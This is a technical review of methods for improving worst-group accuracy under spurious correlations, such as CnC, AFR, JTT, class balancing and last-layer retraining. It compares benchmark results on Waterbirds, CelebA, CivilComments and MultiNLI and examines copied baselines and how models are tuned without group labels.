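Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) made the next large claim in *Correct-N-Contrast*. Their method, CnC, also starts from a regularized ERM model, but it uses that model's predictions to pair examples. A second network learns similar features for images of the same class that the first model classified differently, such as a waterbird on land and a waterbird on water, and dissimilar features for images of different classes that the first model classified alike. This should help because a classifier cannot treat two groups of a class very differently if their features nearly coincide. Zhang and colleagues prove that, within a class, the worst group's loss exceeds the average by at most a constant times the distance between the groups' features, plus a term that shrinks as the groups grow.

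CnC uses group labels only for tuning. Across Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and a set of coloured digits, its worst-group accuracy averaged 0.9 points below group DRO's, and it closed 96% of the gap. In the digits set, 99.5% of the training examples have the colour typical of their class, and worst-group accuracy was 0.0% for ERM, 77.4% for CnC and 78.5% for group DRO. CnC again lowered average accuracy, most of all on CivilComments, where it reached 81.7%, compared with 92.1% for ERM and 89.0% for group DRO.

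Zhang and colleagues gave CnC the true spurious attributes in place of the first model's guesses and changed nothing else, which isolates the value of the labels better than any comparison with group DRO can. Worst-group accuracy rose by 3.2 points on the digits, 1.6 on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA, enough to put CnC slightly ahead of group DRO on all three. So on these datasets, good guesses worked almost as well as the true attributes. But accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced a random 10% of the true attributes on the digits with random ones, from 80.6% to 61.3% for CnC and from 78.4% to 53.8% for JTT. Only 0.5% of those digits break the correlation, so even a few wrong labels outnumber them.

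Spread Spurious Attribute, another method from 2022, comes even closer to group DRO but needs more supervision. It trains one model on the group-labelled validation data to recognise groups, uses that model to label the training set, and then trains a second model with those labels (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Mind the GAP*). Because group labels directly shape the final classifier, the method is not label-free in the sense used here. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists its published scores as 89.0% on Waterbirds, 89.8% on CelebA and 69.9% on CivilComments. The same table gives 91.4%, 88.9% and 70.0% for group DRO.

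That table also includes XRM, which needs no group labels at any stage. It trains twin networks on separate halves of the training data, infers groups from the confident mistakes that each makes on the other's half, and passes those groups to group DRO. It scores 88.1% on Waterbirds, below group DRO with the true groups, and 89.1% and 72.2% on the other two datasets, slightly above it.

Qiu and colleagues made a more modest claim for AFR, a 2023 method that refits the last layer on reweighted held-out examples. After tuning with validation group labels, they report worst-group accuracies of 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. Based on the ERM and group DRO figures in their table, AFR closes 95% of the gap on Waterbirds, 83% on CelebA, 56% on MultiNLI and 90% on CivilComments, a mean of 81%. Most of its improvement over JTT comes from Waterbirds.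 Its advantages are clearer in average accuracy, where it loses 2.8 points, the same as group DRO, and in training time, where it adds about 6% to ERM's, compared with 205% for JTT and 550% for CnC.

Qiu and colleagues also tried a harder task, detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources, where the source is the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was only 4.4% for ERM, 52.3% for JTT and 56.0% for AFR. They give no group DRO result, but DFR, which fits its last layer with group labels, reached 59.8%. AFR's gain over ERM on the worst group came with a drop in average accuracy from 95.3% to 70.1%.

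### Claims from late 2025 and 2026

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was the first of the recent papers to report a higher mean worst-group accuracy than group DRO's over the four standard benchmarks, 82.01% against 81.98%. Its method, NSF (neutralizing spurious features), splits each class into examples whose features lie nearest their own class's centre and examples whose features lie nearer another class's. It then rescales the features to move both parts towards the midpoint of their means, and refits the classifier on equal numbers of examples from each part.

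NSF ties group DRO on average only because it is 9.6 points ahead on CivilComments. It is behind by 0.3 points on Waterbirds and by 4.6 on both CelebA and MultiNLI, and on MultiNLI it closes only 52% of the gap. Li and colleagues use no group labels, but they learn the rescaling on the validation images, which on Waterbirds have balanced backgrounds within each class. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, NSF reached 70.2% on the worst group, compared with 31.2% for ERM and 74.5% for group DRO, which closes 90% of the gap.

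ProME has the highest average of these methods over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, but it also relies on group labels more than most of them. It splits the training examples at the median of a margin, which measures how much closer an example's features are to its own class's prototype than to the other class's. It trains a network to do equally well on both halves, then refits the last layer from scratch on validation data with group labels. It scored 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments, above group DRO on all three. In one of the ablations on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy over three runs averaged 78.9% before the refit and 90.3% after it. Four variants of the first stage differed by 12.2 points before the refit and by 1.3 after it. Given the ERM and group DRO figures in the paper's main table, 78.9% would close about a quarter of the gap. The rest of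 the gain comes from the refit, and DFR, which does the same refit on an ordinary ERM network, already scores 92.9%.

SAGE uses no group labels. It clusters the training images, trains an image generator to imitate each cluster, adds generated images of the rare clusters to the training set, and refits the last layer on a balanced synthetic set. *SAGE* reports 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, which closes 98% and 93% of the gap by its own table. On Waterbirds, adding generated training images alone raised the result only from 73.2% to 77.5%, while refitting the last layer of a network trained on the original images brought it to as much as 88.6%. SAGE relies on CLIP for the clustering and Stable Diffusion for the generated images. Both were pretrained on other data, and JTT and group DRO did not have them, so some of the gap may have closed because of these pretrained models rather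 than a better way of finding groups.

The neural classification trees in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* send each training example down an "easy" or a "hard" branch, depending on whether the current model classifies it correctly, and give each branch its own classifier. They also use no group labels, and reach 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. On the coloured digits they close 93% of the gap. Two other datasets in the paper have little or no gap to close. When the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 with few 8s to learn from, ERM scores 93.9% on the worst group, group DRO 96.8% and the trees 93.7%. The share of the gap closed is therefore slightly negative, although the trees' standard deviation of 2.5 points is nearly as large as the whole gap. On skin lesions, ERM and group DRO score the same on the hardest subset, so the share is undefined.

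The simplest recent method uses blurred images to infer the groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) argues that a fully trained network classifies typical examples by a shared rule and memorizes the exceptions, so blurring should change its predictions on the exceptions more often. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the birds on the wrong background and for 3.5% to 7.3% of the others. Kumar used these changes to form groups and trained a new network with the groups balanced. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when balancing with the true groups. This closes 82% of the gap to balancing with true groups, but would close only 69% of the gap to a group DRO score of 91.4%. The evidence is a single run on one dataset, but unlike most of the larger studies, Kumar trained all three models alike and varied only how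 often each example was drawn.

The table below compares the later claims. Each cell gives the results for ERM, the method and group DRO, followed by the share of the gap closed.

| Method | Figures from | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnC | Zhang and colleagues | tuning | 62.6 / 88.5 / 89.9: 95% | 47.7 / 88.8 / 88.9: 100% | 58.6 / 68.9 / 69.8: 92% |
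| Spread Spurious Attribute | Wang and colleagues | training and tuning, validation set only | 74.9 / 89.0 / 91.4: 85% | 46.9 / 89.8 / 88.9: 102% | 55.6 / 69.9 / 70.0: 99% |
| XRM | Wang and colleagues | none | 74.9 / 88.1 / 91.4: 80% | 46.9 / 89.1 / 88.9: 100% | 55.6 / 72.2 / 70.0: 115% |
| AFR | Qiu and colleagues | tuning | 72.6 / 90.4 / 91.4: 95% | 47.2 / 82.0 / 88.9: 83% | 57.4 / 68.7 / 69.9: 90% |
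| NSF | Li and colleagues | none | 72.6 / 91.1 / 91.4: 99% | 47.2 / 84.3 / 88.9: 89% | 57.1 / 79.5 / 69.9: 175% |
| ProME | Wang and colleagues | training and tuning, validation set only | 74.9 / 93.1 / 91.4: 110% | 46.9 / 89.3 / 88.9: 101% | 55.6 / 78.7 / 70.0: 160% |
| SAGE | *SAGE* | none | 73.2 / 89.5 / 89.9: 98% | 44.6 / 85.7 / 88.9: 93% | not tested |
| Classification trees | *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* | none | 63.3 / 88.0 / 90.7: 90% | 40.3 / 86.1 / 89.3: 93% | not tested |

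### Copied baselines

JTT's 86.7% on Waterbirds is a single result from 2021. The AFR, NSF, ProME, SAGE and classification-tree papers all repeat it unchanged, which may make it look better confirmed than it is. Zhang and colleagues ran JTT themselves and got 83.8%.

Wang and colleagues copied every baseline in their main table from other papers, and say that it is not a controlled comparison. In the AFR paper's comparison on the four standard benchmarks, Qiu and colleagues took the ERM and JTT figures from Liu and colleagues, and the CnC and DFR figures from the papers that introduced those methods. The classification-tree paper copies both its ERM and its group DRO figures, so both ends of its gap come from other people's experiments, although its researchers ran several competing methods themselves on the skin lesions and the unbalanced digits. Kumar copied no figures, and Zhang and colleagues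 ran ERM, JTT and group DRO themselves, copying only the JTT figure for CivilComments.

Copying scores from other papers matters because the ERM and group DRO scores that define the gap differ from paper to paper. In the tables above and Kumar's experiment, ERM's score on Waterbirds ranges from 57.3% to 74.9%. CnC's 88.5% closes 95% of the gap in its own paper, but 82% in Wang and colleagues' table, where ERM scores 74.9% and group DRO scores 91.4%. The scores copied for competing methods can vary too. EIIL, which infers environments from a reference model's failures, has 77.2% on Waterbirds in the CnC paper, 78.7% in the ProME paper and 87.3% in the classification-tree paper.

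Some papers also misreport details of earlier results. *SAGE* attributes its Waterbirds and CelebA baselines to the original papers, but its group DRO figures match the reruns by Zhang and colleagues down to the error ranges. With the original 91.4% on Waterbirds, SAGE would close 90% of the gap instead of 98%. Its CelebA row for JTT without group labels also combines results from two different models in the JTT paper. The worst-group accuracy of 40.6% comes from the model tuned for average accuracy, and the average accuracy of 88.0% comes from the model tuned for the worst group. Li and colleagues mark JTT, CnC and AFR as using no validation group labels, although all three used them for tuning. This error disadvantages their own paper because it hides that NSF needs less supervision than those methods.

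### If the figures are right

Taken at face value, these results mean that group labels on the training set now add little on image tasks. The five later methods that keep group labels out of training and report on both image benchmarks (CnC, AFR, NSF, SAGE and the classification trees) finish within 3 points of group DRO on Waterbirds and within 7 on CelebA. XRM is 3.3 points behind on Waterbirds and marginally ahead on CelebA. Labelling all 162,770 CelebA training images would therefore improve accuracy on blond men by between 0 and 7 points. Labels for tuning would be nearly as dispensable, because the methods that use none do about as well as those that tune with them. There would also have been little progress since 2022, when CnC came within 0.1 points of group DRO on CelebA.

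Group DRO would still have higher average accuracy. On CelebA, those five methods finish 4 to 7 points below ERM, while group DRO finishes only 1 to 3 points below it in the same papers' tables.

MultiNLI would remain the exception. JTT, AFR and NSF close between 48% and 56% of the gap there, and the best score has risen from 72.6% to 73.4% in five years, compared with 77.7% for group DRO. The CnC, ProME, SAGE and classification-tree papers do not include MultiNLI, so the high shares of the gap they report closing come from simple digit tasks or from benchmarks on which JTT had already closed at least three quarters of the gap.

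## Does simple class balancing do as well?

On CivilComments, JTT's error set is nearly the same as the set of toxic comments. That suggests a simpler method, class balancing, which skips the first model and makes every class count equally. It needs only the class labels that ordinary training already uses. Although it ignores groups, it often helps the group on which the model does worst, because that group tends to belong to a rare class.

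CelebA is a good example. Its training set has 24,267 blond faces, and 1,387 of them belong to men. Blond men are therefore under 1% of all faces but 5.7% of blond ones. When the two classes count equally, the blond class has half of the total weight and blond men have 2.9% of it, more than three times their original share. The same calculation for the smallest group in each dataset, using the counts in LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, gives:

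| | Smallest group | Share of the training data | After class balancing | After group balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 2.5% | 25% |
| CelebA | blond men | 0.9% | 2.9% | 25% |
| CivilComments (four groups) | toxic comments without an identity | 4.7% | 21% | 25% |
| MultiNLI | entailed sentences with a negation word | 0.7% | 0.7% | 17% |

Class balancing should help most on CivilComments, where it brings the four coarse groups close to equal size (31%, 19%, 21% and 29% of the data). It changes nothing on MultiNLI, because each class already has a third of the data. On Waterbirds it doubles the share of waterbirds on land but lowers the share of the other rare group, landbirds on water, from 3.8% to 2.5%.

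Class balancing also does not change the mix of groups within each class. Women are 94% of the blond faces in CelebA before and after balancing. In the balanced data, 65% of women and 11% of men are blond, so a model can still improve its accuracy by guessing hair colour from sex.

### Three ways to balance classes

The names of these techniques vary from paper to paper.

- *Subsampling* discards random examples of the larger classes, once and before training, until every class is as small as the smallest. On CelebA it keeps 24,267 of the 138,503 non-blond faces.
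- *Resampling* keeps all the data. For each training example it first picks a class, with equal chances, and then picks an example from that class. Idrissi and colleagues call this reweighting.
- *Loss reweighting* draws examples as usual but multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes, which is 5.71 on CelebA.

Resampling and loss reweighting have the same effect on average. All three techniques can also balance groups, if the training data have group labels.

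### The comparison by Idrissi and colleagues

The Waterbirds rerun by Idrissi and colleagues was part of a larger comparison of class and group balancing with ERM, JTT and group DRO on all four benchmarks. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on every dataset and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so even the label-free methods relied on group labels for tuning. Without those labels, every method's average fell by more than 10 points. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over the five runs.

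| | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 73.5 |
| JTT | no | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 74.1 |
| Class resampling | no | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | no | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 69.6 |
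| Group resampling | yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 80.5 |

On these averages, ERM and group DRO are 7.0 points apart. JTT closes about 9% of that gap and class resampling about 39%. Class resampling also has two fewer settings to tune than JTT and takes about half as long per epoch. Group subsampling, which needs the group labels but no special training objective, closes 76%.

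The table supports the claim that JTT does no better than class resampling, but it is weak evidence that JTT does worse. Almost all of class resampling's lead comes from CelebA, where it is 7.3 points ahead and JTT's standard deviation is 7.7. On the other three datasets, the two methods are within half a point of each other. On CivilComments, they close 76% and 72% of the gap, as one would expect if JTT's error set there mainly rebalances the classes.

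Idrissi and colleagues also tested the differences for statistical significance with the Alexander-Govern test, which checks whether several means could all be equal when their variances differ. They applied it separately to the methods with and without group labels in training. Among the methods without them, they found a significant difference only on CivilComments, which they attribute to the poor score of class subsampling. ERM is also about 6 points behind JTT and class resampling there, roughly three times ERM's standard deviation, so both methods probably help on that dataset. On the other three datasets, the test gives no reason to rank any label-free method above ERM.

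Among the methods that train with group labels, the only significant difference is on MultiNLI, where group DRO leads the next best method by 8.4 points. Class balancing could not have helped on this dataset, but group balancing hardly helps either. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic for a mild correlation. Few pairs contain a negation word, so a good classifier must learn many other things, and group subsampling leaves only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs for training. Group DRO can adjust the weight of each group without discarding any pairs. MultiNLI accounts for over a third of the total gap across the four datasets. Without it, class resampling closes 57% of the gap and JTT closes 14%.

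### When class balancing backfires

Class subsampling did worse than ERM on three of the four datasets. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that it may discard too many examples of the worst group, and they advise against using it. LaBonte and colleagues (2024) say more precisely that subsampling hurts when the larger class contains a small group. On Waterbirds, it cuts the larger class, landbirds, by a factor of 3.31, which leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. On CelebA, the larger class, non-blond people, is split almost evenly between women and men, so subsampling removes examples only from large groups and keeps every blond man.

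That condition does not obviously explain the 51.2% on CivilComments, since 38% of the non-toxic comments mention an identity. But Idrissi and colleagues scored the models on narrower identity groups, some much smaller, and subsampling discards 87% of the non-toxic comments.

Resampling and loss reweighting can fail in a different way, by losing their benefit as training continues. LaBonte and colleagues trained image and text networks to convergence with standard settings and without early stopping. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under both techniques collapsed during training and ended no higher than without balancing. The same thing happened on CelebA with two other families of image network. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfit to the rare group in the smaller class because training repeats each of its members so often. Hill and colleagues later saw the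 same collapse on both datasets when they used either technique to balance groups instead of classes, so group labels do not prevent it.

A result about linear models helps explain why the benefit fades. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, unregularized logistic regression converges to the one with the widest margin to the nearest examples. That boundary depends on which examples are in the training set, not on how often they are sampled. Resampling therefore has no lasting effect, whereas subsampling removes examples and can move the boundary. Idrissi and colleagues found a similar pattern in deep networks. When they allowed only weakly regularized models without early stopping, the average fell by 6.5 points for class resampling and 12 points for group resampling, but by only 1.5 points for group subsampling.

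The good results for class resampling in the main table thus depend on stopping training at the right moment and on the other settings. Among the five best settings for class resampling on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%, while the five best for ERM were within a point of each other. Class resampling may bring no benefit if training runs for the usual time.

LaBonte and colleagues propose *mixture balancing*, which subsamples the larger class to a milder ratio, such as three to one, and then resamples to balance the classes. This repeats the rare class less often than pure resampling and discards less data than pure subsampling. It was the best of their class-balancing techniques on Waterbirds (81.1%, at a ratio of two to one) and CivilComments (77.6%, at three to one). Plain subsampling was best on CelebA (74.1%).

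The form of balancing also affects whether a larger network helps. The same study compared image networks with 3.4 to 88 million parameters and text networks with 4.4 to 109 million. With a suitable form of class balancing, larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points for networks that fit all their training data and up to 40 points for those that did not. With no balancing or an unsuitable form, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as the networks grew, most severely on CivilComments. An earlier study of pretrained networks had found that larger size did not reduce worst-group accuracy, but it did not balance the classes. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated its experiments with balanced classes, larger networks did much better on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but did not change the trend with size.

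### Retraining only the last layer

Class balancing is more reliable when it affects only the last layer. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which popularized last-layer retraining, is based on the observation that an ERM network usually learns the features it needs, such as the shape of a bird, but its last layer relies too much on spurious features.

The original version of DFR refits that layer on half of the validation set, using its group labels. It keeps every example from the smallest group, randomly cuts the other groups to the same size, and fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It repeats this with ten random subsets and averages the results, and it uses the other half of the validation set to choose the penalty strength.

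LaBonte and colleagues (2023) asked how much of this depends on the group labels. They simplified DFR to draw equally from every group, then replaced the groups with classes. Class-balanced retraining needed no group labels, even for tuning, because they left its settings fixed. The table gives the worst-group accuracies. The ERM networks also trained on the held-out examples, so that all methods had the same data.

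| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.6 ± 1.5 | 44.5 ± 3.4 | 59.1 ± 2.2 | 69.1 ± 1.3 |
| ERM with class resampling | 81.9 ± 3.4 | 67.2 ± 5.6 | 61.4 ± 0.7 | 69.2 ± 1.6 |
| Last layer retrained without balancing | 88.0 ± 0.8 | 41.9 ± 1.4 | 57.6 ± 4.2 | 64.6 ± 1.0 |
| Last layer retrained with balanced classes | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 73.7 ± 2.8 | 80.4 ± 0.8 | 64.7 ± 1.1 |
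| DFR (balanced groups) | 92.4 ± 0.9 | 87.0 ± 1.1 | 81.8 ± 1.6 | 70.8 ± 0.8 |

LaBonte and colleagues report that class-balanced retraining achieves 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy on average, compared with 76% without class balancing. These percentages are ratios of raw accuracies, not shares of a gap, and plain ERM already achieves 77% by the same measure. Class-balanced retraining closes 73% of the gap between ERM and DFR, and 71% of the gap between ERM and the group DRO scores that the paper takes from earlier work.

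The CivilComments scores here are not comparable with those of Idrissi and colleagues, because the version of the dataset used here merges all identities, leaving four groups to score models on. Group DRO reaches about 80% on this merged version and about 70% on the version with separate identities. Comparing a method's score on the merged version with group DRO's score on the other would therefore overstate the method's performance by about 10 points.

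The Waterbirds result also needs a correction, because the held-out images came from the validation set, whose backgrounds are already balanced within each class. LaBonte and colleagues avoided this in another experiment by using only the training set. They trained a network on 95% of it with class resampling, retrained the last layer on the other 5% with balanced classes, and compared the result with class-resampled ERM on the whole training set. On Waterbirds, retraining no longer helped (72.4% against 72.6%). It still raised worst-group accuracy from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments, but lowered it from 67.4% to 64.4% on MultiNLI.

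They called the gains a "free lunch" because retraining used no extra data or labels, but they could not explain why it helped. The 5% had the same group imbalance as the rest, so it was unclear why a new last layer should favour the rare groups.

### The implicit group-balancing explanation

Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte, tried to solve this puzzle in 2025. They first suspected that long training squeezes the features of each class towards a single point, determined mostly by the majority group, and that this does not happen to unseen examples. Their measurements did not support this idea, since the features had not collapsed in this way even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

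They then tested whether the group balance of the held-out data was responsible. They removed examples to set the ratio of minority to majority groups separately in the training and held-out sets, while keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they trained the ERM networks on both sets together. Retraining the last layer beat ERM only when the held-out set had the better group balance, and it did harm when that balance was worse.

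In a second experiment, Hill and colleagues kept the benchmarks' natural proportions and took the held-out images for Waterbirds from the training set. They trained ERM networks in four ways (without balancing and with each of the three forms of class balancing), then retrained the last layer of each network in the same four ways. Without any balancing, retraining was no better than ERM on any dataset. Class-balanced retraining generally matched the best class-balanced ERM network, even when it started from a bad one. On CelebA, for instance, ERM with loss reweighting did very poorly, but class-balanced retraining raised that network to the level of ERM with subsampling.

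The gain from class-balanced retraining therefore came largely from a weak baseline. The 2023 comparison used ERM networks trained with class resampling, which is prone to collapse on CelebA and CivilComments, the two datasets where retraining helped. Training a linear layer on fixed features does not have this instability. Scores from separate papers fit this explanation: class-balanced retraining reached 74.1% on CelebA and 80.7% on CivilComments, while the best class-balanced training of whole networks in the 2024 paper reached 74.1% and 77.6%, although with a different image network on CelebA.

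Hill and colleagues extend the explanation to AFR, which gives more weight to held-out examples that the first model predicts badly. They call this weighting *implicit group balancing* because it favours rare groups without using group labels. Their argument for AFR relies on its formula, which reduces to class-balanced retraining when the setting γ is zero, and on experiments Qiu and colleagues had already published.

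But group balance does not explain everything. The strongest counterexample is SELF, which adjusts the last layer on a few selected examples. On CelebA, LaBonte and colleagues found that blond men, the worst group, made up 25% of the examples that the finished network got wrong, the same share as in a perfectly balanced set, but only 2% of those on which it disagreed with an early-stopped copy of itself. Selecting either kind of example gave nearly the same worst-group accuracy, 85% and 84% respectively. On CivilComments, the misclassified examples had the largest share of the worst group but gave the lowest accuracy. Hill and colleagues themselves found three combinations on CelebA and CivilComments that beat every ERM network by more than a standard deviation, and they accept that the particular examples may matter.

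### What label-free methods add to class balancing

In the rerun by Idrissi and colleagues, JTT did no better than simple class balancing on any of the four datasets. AFR and SELF do seem to improve on class balancing, but the size of the gain depends on the dataset, and most of the evidence comes from the papers that introduced them.

AFR is the easiest to separate into parts, because γ controls how far it departs from class balancing. Qiu and colleagues ran it with several fixed values of γ and no other tuning:

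| | ERM | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 | γ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 72.3 | 76.2 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 72.1 | 61.0 |

At γ = 1, AFR gives a badly predicted example at most 2.7 times the weight of a well predicted one of the same class, so it is still close to class balancing. On CelebA, this setting provides 28.7 of the 33.9 points that AFR gains at its best setting. Heavier weighting adds about 5 more points and then does harm, probably because the extra weight goes mostly to blond women. On Waterbirds, mild weighting gives no improvement, and the whole 12-point gain comes from emphasizing badly predicted examples.

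AFR's gain of 5.5 points over ERM on MultiNLI must also come from its emphasis on examples that the first model gets wrong, since the classes are already balanced. Qiu and colleagues searched values of γ from 100 upwards on this dataset, which puts almost all the weight on the most confident errors. On CivilComments, AFR's 68.7% is only about a point above tuned class resampling.

SELF shows a similar pattern across datasets. Its best version overall, which selects examples by disagreement with an early-stopped copy of the model, scored 83.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 73.7% and 64.7% for class-balanced retraining. On Waterbirds and CivilComments the two methods were within 1.3 points of each other. Part of the gain on CelebA does not come from selection, since SELF with randomly chosen examples reached 80.2%, with a standard deviation of 6.4. SELF also starts from the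 existing last layer instead of a new one, and it tunes its settings with group labels, which class-balanced retraining does not. Either difference could account for some of the improvement. On MultiNLI, SELF was only 1.6 points better than plain ERM.

CnC may add more on CelebA. It scores 88.8% in its own paper, 5.9 points above the best class resampling score in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues. CnC changes the features, so it avoids the limit on reweighting that Qiu and colleagues found on this dataset.

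Label-free methods thus improve on class balancing on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, but there is little sign that JTT, AFR or SELF does so on CivilComments. Newer papers often make this hard to check. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* compares its classification trees with eight other methods, none of which is plain class balancing. The trees' 86.1% on CelebA closes 93% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, but it would close only half of the gap between group DRO and the 82.9% that Idrissi and colleagues obtained with class resampling. This last comparison mixes results from different papers, so it gives only a rough idea of how much of a reported gain on CelebA may be due to the rarity of blond hair.

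## What happens when group labels are missing for tuning too?

Many of the label-free methods described so far still use group labels to choose their settings. For JTT, these settings are how long the first model trains, how many copies are made of each example it gets wrong, how strongly large weights are penalized, and when the second model stops training. Liu and colleagues trained a model for each combination they tried, then used group labels on the validation data to select the one with the highest worst-group accuracy.

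Those candidates can differ widely. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that infers groups from a first model's errors. On Waterbirds, the method's worst-group accuracy peaked at 79% when the first model's training was stopped at exactly the right moment and fell to 68% without early stopping.

### Tuning for average accuracy

Average accuracy is the obvious substitute for worst-group accuracy when tuning, since it needs no group labels. Liu and colleagues retuned three label-free methods on average accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

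| | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

All three methods end up below the 72.6% and 47.2% that ERM reached in the same paper, but ERM was tuned with group labels. A fairer comparison is with the standard ERM models of Sagawa and colleagues, which reached 60.0% and 41.1%, and JTT has almost no advantage over those.

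Average accuracy is a poor guide for tuning because, like average loss in training, it barely reflects errors on small groups. A model could misclassify every blond man in CelebA's validation set and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker penalties and longer training, which removes the regularization that both these methods and group DRO depend on.

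Methods that train with group labels suffer as well. Idrissi and colleagues repeated the model selection in their comparison using average validation accuracy. These are the mean worst-group accuracies over the four standard benchmarks:

| | Group labels in training | Tuned for worst group | Tuned for average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| JTT | no | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
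| Class resampling | no | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | no | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
| Group resampling | yes | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |

ERM tuned on a validation set with group labels (73.5%) beats group DRO trained with group labels but tuned without them (65.6%). Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for model selection. In practice, group DRO would rarely be tuned without group labels, since anyone with a fully labelled training set could set part of it aside for tuning. This isn't possible for label-free methods, whose training sets have no group labels. When every method is tuned for average accuracy, JTT scores 3.5 points below ERM, while class resampling closes 68% of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

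### How few labels are enough?

Liu and colleagues also tuned JTT on smaller validation sets that still had group labels:

| Share of the validation set | All | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7 | 84.0 | 86.9 | 76.0 |
| CelebA | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.2 |

The drop at one twentieth of the validation set is on Waterbirds, although the paper's caption places it on CelebA. A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is only 119 images, while a twentieth of CelebA's is 993.

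The small number of waterbirds on land can easily explain the drop. According to *SAGE*, the full Waterbirds validation set has 133 of them, so a twentieth of the set contains about 7. If a model is right on 85% of such birds, an accuracy estimate from 7 of them has a standard error of more than 13 points, compared with 3 points for all 133. With a tenth of the set, the standard error is still about 10 points, so the 86.9% may be partly luck. CelebA's smallest sample had only about 9 blond men, yet the score held up, perhaps because fewer of the candidate settings were bad.

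Tuning also needs fewer group labels on Waterbirds than it usually would, because the validation set has balanced backgrounds. If the validation set had the training set's proportions, its 1,199 images would include about 14 waterbirds on land, and a twentieth of the set would usually include one or none.

This noise can make worst-group tuning counterproductive. In experiments with algorithms designed to serve many groups at once, *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that tuning for the worst group worked with 26,000 training points per run but was unreliable with 260. The paper recommends tuning by overall loss when data are scarce, but on the standard benchmarks that would bring back the problem with average accuracy. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) offers a compromise for data with many groups. Choosing settings by the mean accuracy of the three worst groups gave higher worst-group test accuracy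 than choosing by the single worst group.

### Choosing by the worst class

Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that *worst-class accuracy* is a much better substitute than average accuracy. It is a model's accuracy on the class where it does worst, so it needs only class labels. On six datasets, they used several rules to choose when to stop many training runs, and compared each choice with the best possible one, made with knowledge of the test groups. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost. MIMIC-CXR, like CheXpert, contains chest X-rays, MIMICNotes contains clinical notes, and MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs.

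| Highest | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MIMIC-CXR | MIMICNotes | MetaShift | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

A second comparison used worst-class accuracy to choose all the settings as well as the stopping point. The methods then scored less than 2 points lower on average without validation group labels than with them.

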